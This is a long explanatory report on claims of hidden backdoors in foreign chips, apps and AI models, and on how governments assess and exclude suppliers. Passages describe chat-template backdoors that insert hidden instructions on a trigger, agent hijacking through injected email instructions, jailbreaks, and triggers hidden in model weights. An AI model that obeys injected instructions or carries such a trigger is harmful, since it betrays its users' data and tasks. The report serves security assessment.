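In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. It said that the chips gave attackers a way into the servers and that the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article relied on 17 unnamed sources.

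Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021, but it did not provide a board for outsiders to examine with either article.

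That omission is strong evidence against the story. An extra component on a board is far easier to find than a few changed cells inside a chip, because an inspector can compare the board with its drawings or X-ray it. If the operation had reached almost 30 companies, many people would have had access to an altered board, and one of them could have shown it to an independent laboratory. The denials alone would be weaker evidence, since all three companies had a commercial interest in making them. A much smaller operation than the one Bloomberg described could have left no public trace.

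The report about solar inverters is more plausible and equally hard to check. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid, and many connect to the internet for maintenance. In May 2025, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. A hidden radio could bypass the firewall that a power company uses to block unwanted connections. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found.

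Manufacturers use radios in inverters for remote maintenance and may put the same board into products for several markets, so an undocumented radio could be the result of carelessness. To decide whether this was planted functionality, an outsider would need at least the model number, photographs of the board and a record of what the radio sends and to whom. With that information, any laboratory could buy the same model and repeat the examination. The public account gives none of these details, so it justifies opening up more inverters but does not establish sabotage.

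### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China made a similar accusation against an American product. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20, an AI processor that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator's statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely.

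Those are reasons to ask questions, but the statement described no circuit, suspicious connection or test result. A WeChat account with reported links to Chinese state television went further, claiming that hardware backdoors could shut the H20 down remotely, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. A laboratory could prove that by making an H20 stop working on command. China has the chips and the laboratories, and a successful demonstration would embarrass Washington, so the accusation becomes weaker the longer Beijing goes without publishing one.

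Nvidia replied with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips contain any of the three and argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The post distinguishes such a switch from optional software that customers install and control. The denial is weak evidence, because a guilty company would say the same and the post contains nothing an outsider could test. China could not easily have settled the matter by imaging the chips either, because it would have needed Nvidia's design file and a reason to trust it.

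The post also recalls the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read the messages it encrypted. The government announced this access, so the chip was not planted functionality in the sense used here. But it is a precedent for the US government wanting special access built into American hardware, which makes China's suspicion easier to understand.

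### What American location checks would change

The tracking proposal that China's regulator mentioned has come close to becoming law. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December the last of the responsible congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

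The Chip Security Act would not necessarily add anything to a chip. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, but it could also be periodic inspections at the customer's site. Rehman objects that customers could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit.

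The technical option measures delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The time *t* between message and answer limits how far away the chip can be:

*distance* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for an answer over fibre, while a chip in the same city could reply in one or two. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. A slow answer is ambiguous, however, because an ordinary network problem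 can also cause it.

Nvidia's public and private positions on such checks have differed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Foster added that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

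Nvidia's products support Foster's account. By December 2025 the company had demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay of its replies to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Customers could choose whether to install it. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to run its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

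Transformer reports that researchers had already demonstrated location checks on the H100, so China's regulator was right that tracking was technically feasible in 2025. But this doesn't show that Nvidia had secretly built tracking into the H20. Nvidia's 2025 tracking software was visible and optional, and the company planned it first for Blackwell, a newer generation of chips. A tracking tool that the law or a sales contract openly requires isn't hidden from the buyer either, even if the buyer doesn't want it.

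China has better grounds to worry about future control. If customers must run Nvidia's software and keep it connected to Nvidia's servers, Washington could demand that the company use that connection for more. The Chip Security Act would allow officials to locate a chip but not to disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Anyone who could refuse or withdraw that licence would have something close to the remote shutdown capability that China accused Nvidia of hiding.

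### Trusted foundries

A government can control who makes its chips instead of inspecting finished ones. The US Department of Defense began its Trusted Foundry programme in the early 2000s by signing a contract with IBM. It later extended the idea to more suppliers, and a defence agency now accredits companies that design, manufacture, package or test chips for sensitive uses. Accreditation covers matters such as who owns the company, who can enter the site, whether staff have security clearance and how the company protects design files.

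Unlike microscopy, this approach makes every kind of trojan harder to insert, including those that inspectors can't see. Dorschel and colleagues also put such controls first. They recommend that designers authenticate the files they send to a foundry, restrict access to them and log every change, because these measures reduce the opportunities for tampering before anyone has to inspect a chip.

Accreditation does not show that a particular chip is clean. A vetted employee can still be disloyal, and a clean factory will manufacture a trojan already present in a purchased block of the design. Designers also cannot rely on making the layout tamper-proof. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 chip designers tried to harden layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process against three attackers, and even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

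The choice of factories is also narrow. In 2015, IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main owner is an Abu Dhabi state fund, so the Pentagon had to make new arrangements for its most important trusted supplier. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018. TSMC makes most of the best AI processors, and a government that insisted on its own factory would have to accept older, slower chips.

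Most countries do not even have that option. The European Union is investing in domestic chip production, but *Unlocking Hardware Security* (Walendy, e7p and Becker) argues that this will take a long time and that buyers need a way to check chips now. The paper's imaging method could help a European company that designs its own chip and has it made in Asia. But a European ministry that buys Nvidia processors would first have to persuade Nvidia to hand over the layout files.

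## What has been found in the apps and files around foreign AI models?

Apps and model files are much easier to examine than chips. Anyone who can download a copy can take it apart without destroying the original, usually without the maker's help. Independent investigators have made specific findings this way, and others can repeat their work.

### How inspectors look inside

Apps usually come as machine code or compressed scripts that are hard to read. Inspectors decompile them into readable code, as they do with firmware, and search it for internet addresses, encryption keys and functions that read personal data. They can also attach a tool to the running app that logs every call to a chosen function, with its inputs and outputs.

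To record an app's network traffic, inspectors route the phone's connection through a computer they control. Most apps encrypt what they send, so the inspectors install their own certificate on the phone, which lets the computer decrypt each message and pass it on. Some apps reject unfamiliar certificates, so inspectors have to modify them. A recording covers only what the app did during the session.

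Model files need a different tool because some of them can run code when a program opens them. A scanner reads the file without loading it and lists the functions the file would call.

### DeepSeek's iPhone app

DeepSeek's app topped Apple's download chart in late January 2025. Within two weeks, NowSecure, an American company that sells app testing, had decompiled the app, run it on real iPhones and recorded its traffic (NowSecure, 2025). The company urged businesses and government agencies to remove the app and reported that several governments and the US military had already banned it.

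Several of the findings were ordinary security flaws. iOS blocks unencrypted connections by default, but DeepSeek had turned this protection off for its whole app. On first launch, the app sent the phone's language, operating system and other device details over an unencrypted connection, where anyone on the network path could read or alter them. The app also encrypted a user ID with Triple DES, an outdated method, using a key written into the app itself. NowSecure found the key in the decompiled code, then logged the encryption calls in the running app to confirm what the key protected. It also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a cache on the phone, though an attacker would normally need physical access to the unlocked phone.

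NowSecure warns in its summary that these flaws could expose users' prompts, but its list of 28 network addresses suggests a smaller problem. Only two of the addresses use unencrypted connections, both for the device check at startup, and all the chat addresses use encryption.

The DeepSeek app would still send data to Chinese companies even if DeepSeek fixed every flaw. Chats go to DeepSeek, which stores data in China, according to its privacy policy. Device data goes to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. This data includes the phone's name, which often contains the owner's name. Network addresses don't reliably show where the data ends up. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States registered to an American telecommunications company, but a recording made on the phone can't show whether that server forwards anything to China.

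NowSecure's co-founder left open whether the flaws were deliberate, saying that DeepSeek was neglecting basic security practices "either intentionally or unintentionally", according to AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers*. Carelessness is the better explanation, because DeepSeek receives every chat anyway and gains nothing from weak encryption on the way. The name of the function with the fixed key also suggests that it came from ByteDance's analytics library and not from DeepSeek's own programmers. One argument for intent is that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American internet providers in 2024 and could have read unencrypted traffic there. But those two connections would have given them only device data, which the Chinese state could more easily demand from companies in China.

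The app therefore contained vulnerabilities and sent data to China, mostly as disclosed in its privacy policy, but none of the findings amounts to planted functionality. An agency can still have good reason to ban the app, because officials who type confidential material into it are giving that material to a company subject to Chinese law, however good the encryption is.

### The altered apostrophe in Claude Code

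China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 came without any technical evidence. Its complaint about Claude Code, a year later, concerned code that anyone could inspect.

Claude Code is a programming assistant made by the American AI company Anthropic. It runs on a developer's computer, where it can read files and run commands, and it sends requests to an AI model on a server. Anthropic doesn't permit its use in China, but many Chinese developers reach it through proxy servers and resellers. In mid-2026 a Reddit user accused Anthropic of hiding spyware in the program. On 30 June a developer who goes by Thereallo published the relevant code from version 2.1.196 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

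Claude Code includes the date in the background information it sends to the model, in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Before writing that sentence, the program checked whether the user had directed it to a server other than Anthropic's own. If not, the sentence stayed normal. Otherwise the program compared the server's name with a list of domains, which included Chinese companies and resellers of AI access, and with a list of keywords such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", another Chinese AI developer. It recorded the result in the apostrophe:

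| Name of the chosen server | Character in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| On neither list | ' (straight apostrophe) |
| Matches a listed domain | ’ (curly apostrophe) |
| Contains a listed keyword | ʼ (modifier apostrophe) |
| Both | ʹ (prime) |

If the computer's clock was also set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. Four kinds of apostrophe and two date styles give eight combinations, so the marker carried at most three bits of information. Anthropic had scrambled both lists inside the program, so a simple text search would not have found the names.

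On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, the database said the program could send sensitive information, including the user's region and identity identifiers, to remote servers without consent. It told users to uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the backdoor code. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, reported that the affected versions date from April to late June.

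The published code supports only part of this warning. The program passed on a hint about the user's region without asking. But it checked the time zone only when the user had chosen a server other than Anthropic's, so a developer in Shanghai who reached Anthropic's own server through a VPN would have sent an ordinary date. The marker contained no name or account number and did not reveal which listed domain the user had chosen. The same part of the program could add the user's email address in plain text, which may be what the ministry meant.

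Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed the mechanism in a post quoted in CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. He called it an experiment, launched in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and "protect against distillation" (training a rival model on Claude's answers). He said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the marker in the next day's release. The code fits this explanation well, because it reacted to proxies and resellers and ignored users who connected directly.

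Chow reported that Anthropic also replied that people in China were never authorised to use the product. That reply does not cover a developer in Germany, for example, who used one of the listed proxies and got the same marker. Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have sent the information openly, in a documented field. But a reseller could delete such a field from the requests passing through its server, so Anthropic had a practical reason to hide the signal. Hiding it still gave only weak protection, because anyone who knew about the marker could change the server's name or the clock. According to the security company Penligent, Anthropic had not published a technical account of how its servers processed the marker or how long it kept the data.

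The function is a backdoor in the broad sense used here, though a very small one. Anthropic put it in deliberately and hid it, and it stayed inactive until the user chose another server. It also disclosed something the user had not agreed to disclose, which is against the user's interest, if only slightly. It fails the stricter test that Zdziarski proposed, because it gave nobody access to the developer's machine. A supplier that wanted to steal a customer's source code would hardly need such a function, since Claude Code openly sends code to the server to work.

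Even the Chinese security company Antiy, in *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026), rejects the label "spyware" for lack of evidence and prefers "backdoor risk". It treats the marker as confirmed but says that outsiders cannot verify what Anthropic's servers did with it. Thereallo wrote that the marker was "not a malicious feature". "Undisclosed tracking marker" would be more accurate than the name either the government or the company used.

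A traffic recording would probably have missed the marker. Thereallo's computer, which had the default settings, produced the ordinary sentence. To find the marker this way, a tester would have had to choose a listed server and then notice that one apostrophe differed from another. The condition and its effect were both readable in the code, but about three months passed between the first affected version and the public discovery, even though many professional programmers used the program every day.

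### Model files that can run code

A buyer who distrusts a supplier's app can download an open-weight model and run it with other software. Most people get the weights and accompanying files from Hugging Face, an American website where anyone can publish a model, so a harmful file may come from a stranger who repackaged the model rather than from its developer.

For years, many developers stored weights with pickle, the programming language Python's general-purpose format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can call almost any function on the computer. Someone can add a command that runs as soon as a program opens the file, before the model runs. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, these files often end in .bin, .pt or .pth.

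Scanners for pickle files compare the functions each file calls with lists of safe and dangerous ones. This works well against crude attacks, because a file that holds only weights does not need to start a command line or open a network connection, but it is not reliable against an attacker who has studied the scanner. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face with malicious commands at the start of deliberately broken pickle files. A program that opened one of these files would run the commands before it reached the damaged part, and Hugging Face's scanner had not marked the files as unsafe.

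Safetensors files are safer than pickle files because they contain no instructions for the loading program to execute. Each file begins with a short header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. A bug in the loading program could still cause trouble, but an inspector can review that program once and use it for every model. Newer versions of PyTorch also restrict by default what a pickle file can do.

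The safetensors format protects only the weights file. Some models also come with Python files that describe the network's structure, which run only if the user permits it. DeepSeek, for example, published its V3 model with safetensors weights and separate Python files. For well-known models, a buyer can often avoid such files by using the standard version built into common software.

### Instructions hidden in a template

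A model file can carry instructions for the model even if its weights contain no executable code. Language models take conversations in a particular layout, with markers that show who wrote each message. A small program called a chat template puts the user's messages in this layout before the model receives them. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, can store the template in the same file as the weights.

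In July 2025 the security company Pillar Security showed that an attacker could take a good model, leave its weights alone and edit its template to add a hidden instruction to certain conversations. If a user asks for a web page, for example, the instruction could be to include a link to the attacker's site. The user sees only their question and the answer. Because the template can contain conditions, it can leave every other conversation unchanged, so ordinary test questions will probably not trigger the hidden instruction.

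Publishers often offer one model in several GGUF files of different sizes, and Pillar also pointed out that Hugging Face's website showed the template from only one of them. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the file most people download. According to Pillar, Hugging Face did not consider this a vulnerability in its platform, so users have to check the files themselves. Pillar demonstrated a possible attack but did not claim to have caught a foreign developer using it.

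This is a true backdoor, with a trigger and a hidden effect, but a buyer can find it without any special knowledge of neural networks. The template is readable text, and the original developer's version can serve as a reference copy. The buyer should:

- extract the template from the exact file that will be used and compare it with the developer's own, then have someone explain every difference;
- choose safetensors over pickle where possible, and open any pickle file only on an isolated machine after a scan;
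- read any Python files that come with the model before allowing them to run;
- block the machine's internet access and record any attempted connection;
- store checksums of the approved files and repeat the checks after every update.

Model weights can't open a network connection on their own, so if a machine running a chatbot without tools attempts a connection, the attempt comes from the surrounding software. If the model can use tools, such as a web browser, the model's output may have triggered the attempt.

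None of these checks covers what the model has learned to do. NowSecure recommended that organisations run DeepSeek's model themselves or use another company's hosted version, but warned that the censorship built into the model would remain. A backdoor in the weights would remain too. A safetensors file cannot take over the computer that loads it, but a model loaded from it could still write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears in a prompt.

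## What do government assessments of foreign AI models test, and what do bans rest on?

Few buyers have the staff or computers to study how a large model behaves. The United States government has started doing this for Chinese models and publishing the results. It measures ability, security and censorship, but none of its published results for the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models described below comes from a search for a hidden trigger. It banned DeepSeek from federal systems in 2026 mostly because of where the company stores data and which laws it has to obey.

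### CAISI's mandate and method

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the testing. In July 2025 the Trump administration directed CAISI, in America's AI Action Plan, to evaluate advanced Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must assess what American and rival systems can do, how widely people use foreign ones, and what security vulnerabilities and foreign influence could come with them. The plan also lists backdoors among the possibilities to examine, though NIST's summary doesn't mention them.

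By the summer of 2026 CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, by the count in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Four of them covered the following:

| Models | Published | What the testers measured |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, censorship, downloads |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Ability, censorship, downloads |
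| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Ability, hijacking, jailbreaking, refusal of dangerous requests |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Ability to attack computers, refusal of dangerous requests |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method in the most detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, which kept the test questions from the developer and meant that the same model answered all of them. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI warned that the developers' own online services might give different results, so its findings don't necessarily apply to people who use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's website.

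CAISI had the weights on its own machines and could have run white-box tests, but the GLM-5.2 report includes only tests of what the model writes or does.

### Ability

Much of the work compares Chinese and American models on tasks with known answers. NIST reported that the best American model in the DeepSeek evaluation solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best model. Two months later, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent on CVE-Bench, in which models attack software with publicly known flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6 percent. The gap had narrowed by June 2026, when CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old.

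CAISI combines results from many tests with item response theory, a method developed for exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A computer then finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit the recorded successes and failures. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has about a 91 percent chance. This is a sensible way to rank models, but a single ability score does not reveal rare exceptions, because a model that answered thousands of questions well and sabotaged one would get almost the same score as a model that answered them all well.

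CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computers. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Another test had 41 tasks, each of which gave the model a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the tasks.

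These numbers matter to anyone worried about criminals using the model, but less to a ministry that wants to know whether the model contains a backdoor. A backdoor could, however, do more damage in a skilled model with access to the ministry's network.

### Hijacking and jailbreaking

Two of CAISI's security tests cover what outsiders and users can make a model do, so they are less like a search for planted functionality than they sound.

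An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by reading email or running programs. Agent hijacking works because the model reads instructions and data in the same form. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's messages and one contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger, a hijacked agent will follow it. CAISI tests this in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's task.

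Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or downloaded and ran malware. NIST's summary gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. A buyer would need both, because rates of 12 percent against 1 percent and 60 percent against 5 percent give the same ratio but pose different levels of risk.

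GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, used the most effective one for each combination of attacker's task and hiding place, and never hijacked the model. CAISI then used a program that generates attacks, tests them on the model and keeps improving them. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models.

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get past a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks step by step, apparently because nothing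 in the wording was openly malicious. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. Refusals are a weak protection in an open-weight model anyway, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

A bad result in either test shows a vulnerability but doesn't suggest that anyone planted it, since a developer that did little safety training would get the same result. A good result is also weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because its maker could train it to resist every known attack and still obey one secret phrase. The 31 public attacks could not include that phrase, and CAISI's attack-inventing program would have had to find it by chance. Such programs improve attacks that partly succeed, and a phrase that is almost right may have no effect.

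Poor resistance to hijacking makes a backdoor less useful, because a supplier that wanted to misuse a customer's agent would hardly need a secret trigger if an instruction in an ordinary email worked.

### Censorship

The censorship tests come closest to testing for planted behaviour. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. In Chinese, its answers agreed with an average of about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with about 7 percent in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. In the earlier evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did.

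The behaviour in Kimi K2 Thinking therefore depends on the language of the question, and a tester who used only English would have missed most of it. But this condition was much easier to guess than a well-chosen trigger would be. Chinese rules openly require AI services to follow the official line on politics, so CAISI knew what to look for and which language to use.

CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship in Chinese as similar to that of R1-0528, a DeepSeek model released several months earlier. That result does not support the claim in Just Security's article that CAISI has found each new Chinese model more closely aligned with the party.

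### No published search for a trigger

Testers could look for a trigger without using the model's weights by choosing plausible conditions, such as a future date, the name of a government department or the presence of military files, and comparing the model's results on the same tasks with and without each condition. With the weights, they could also search for inputs that sharply change the model's behaviour. The GLM-5.2 report describes each of its benchmarks, and none uses either method. The tests described for the two Kimi models don't use them either, and NIST's summary of the DeepSeek findings mentions no such test.

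UK AISI and CAISI may also have faced a practical obstacle with Kimi K3, because they probably could not have searched its weights before publishing their assessment. They published it on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

CAISI may have done more than it has published. The official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in a Just Security article that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Unpublished work can't reassure outside buyers, though. A hospital or foreign ministry can learn a good deal from the public assessments about how GLM-5.2 handles a malicious email, but it can't learn from them whether Z.ai hid anything in the model.

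### How the United States excludes a supplier

An American ban doesn't have to wait for such a finding. Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) in 2018, after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ordered agencies to stop using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A FASCSA order can exclude a supplier, which stops agencies from buying its products, or require agencies to remove products they already have. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) sets out most of the process:

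1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, investigates a supplier or product and recommends exclusion, removal or both. It does not publish the recommendation.
2. The council notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond unless it gets an extension.
3. Three officials decide separately. The Secretary of Homeland Security is responsible for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) for intelligence systems. Each can adopt the recommendation, change it or reject it.
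4. The government publishes any resulting order, and agencies that can't comply may ask for an exception.
5. The supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of receiving notice of the order.

The council looks for suppliers and products that pose an unacceptable risk. It can find such a risk without finding anything harmful in a product, and the public may never learn its reasons. For example, the DNI issued the first FASCSA order in September 2025 against the Swiss software company Acronis. The official entry, quoted in Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security*, describes the basis only as information already given to Acronis in its notice.

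### The DeepSeek orders

DHS, the DNI and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued FASCSA orders against DeepSeek in 2026. The Department of War and the DNI gave no details of their reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), so outsiders can judge only the DHS order.

IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) identifies the DeepSeek order as Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, dated 24 July. That date has the most support, including from MeriTalk and from a law firm's notice to contractors in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). However, CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*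 (2026) gives 26 July. The order took effect on 24 July, but the public learned of it only on 19 October.

The DHS order required civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to take their products off government systems immediately. An agency could request an exception within 60 days of the order's issue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). It had to explain why it needed one, such as the effect on an essential task, and how it would reduce the risk in the meantime. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that also examined the Contec patient monitor, decided on the requests. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the article was published. The agencies presumably received the order in July, but a contractor who first learned of it from the article was too late to ask its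 agency to apply.

The ban changed little for many officials. The Commerce Department and the Navy had already barred DeepSeek from government devices, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that Congress restricted it in intelligence systems in late 2025.

### Which reasons rest on an examination

DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". The reasons it gave, as quoted or summarised by news outlets, have very different kinds of support:

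| DHS's reason | What supports it | Does it apply to a copy on an American server? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has broad access to company systems | Chinese law and the location of the data | No |
| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal data and may let it track users | How the online service works | No |
| Prompts from officials may carry sensitive information to China | How the service works and where it stores data | No |
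| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Examination of the app | No |
| The models may give inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | Testing can measure this, and CAISI's censorship tests did so in part | Yes |
| The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Only the app findings, in the passage quoted by TechRadar | Yes |

The data-related reasons for bans are sound even without laboratory testing. CyberScoop correctly notes that some of the privacy concerns would also apply to American models, but an American agency has more reason to worry when the information reaches China.

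The malware claim is much weaker. The next sentence in the order, as quoted by TechRadar, begins with "Indeed" and cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. NowSecure's findings about that app, such as device details sent without encryption, don't show what is in the weights. If DHS had found malware in the files that accompany a DeepSeek model, it could have named the file so that anyone could download and check it. MeriTalk reports that DHS cited vulnerabilities identified by forensic analyses, but doesn't specify whether the analysts had examined an app or a model. China's accusation about the H20 had the same shortcoming.

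The weakness matters because the ban also seems to cover an agency that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own machines (see the last column of the table). Such an agency sends no prompts to China, creates no account and doesn't use the iPhone app. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) reports that The Register and Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, both read the ban that way. Moussouris considers this excessive because hosting in the United States removes most of the data risk.

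DHS had better evidence available for such a broad ban in CAISI's measurements of hijacking and jailbreaking weaknesses. Those weaknesses remain in the model wherever it runs, and an agency has good reason not to let a model that follows strangers' instructions handle its email. The published accounts of the order don't mention CAISI's results.

### The case for exclusion without proof

A government that chooses a supplier is not a court deciding guilt. It can refuse to buy a product because it distrusts the people who made it, and a simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that the product contains or will receive a harmful function, *L* the damage that function would do, and *C* the extra cost of using another supplier. Exclusion is worthwhile when

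*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a breach would cost an agency $500 million, and a comparable American model would cost $1 million more than the foreign one. The agency should switch to the American model if it thinks *p* is above 0.2 percent. A clean test result lowers *p* only if the test would probably have found the function, and none of CAISI's published tests was designed to find a trigger. A cautious agency could therefore accept everything in the GLM-5.2 report and still decline to use the model.

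The Commerce Department set a precedent in June 2024 when it prohibited Kaspersky's products throughout the United States. According to Just Security, the department reasoned that Russian law obliged the company to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has deep access to its users' computers, so the risk was unacceptable however well the product performed.

The Kaspersky precedent fits DeepSeek's online service well but a downloaded model less well. Kaspersky could change its software on customers' computers at any time, while DeepSeek can't alter a file an agency has already downloaded. A downloaded model can also access only what the agency connects it to, so most of the risk comes from what was in the weights when the agency downloaded them.

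The calculation also sets no clear limit on whom to exclude. Nobody can show that *p* is zero for an American model, so a large enough *L* would justify excluding almost any developer. The argument therefore depends largely on distrust of Chinese law, which applies to every Chinese developer. Yet CyberScoop notes that DeepSeek is the only one named in the order. The order does not name Moonshot or Z.ai, although CAISI found their models more capable than the DeepSeek models it had tested before. DHS's published reasons do not explain the difference, but it may arise because the FASCSA process deals with suppliers individually.

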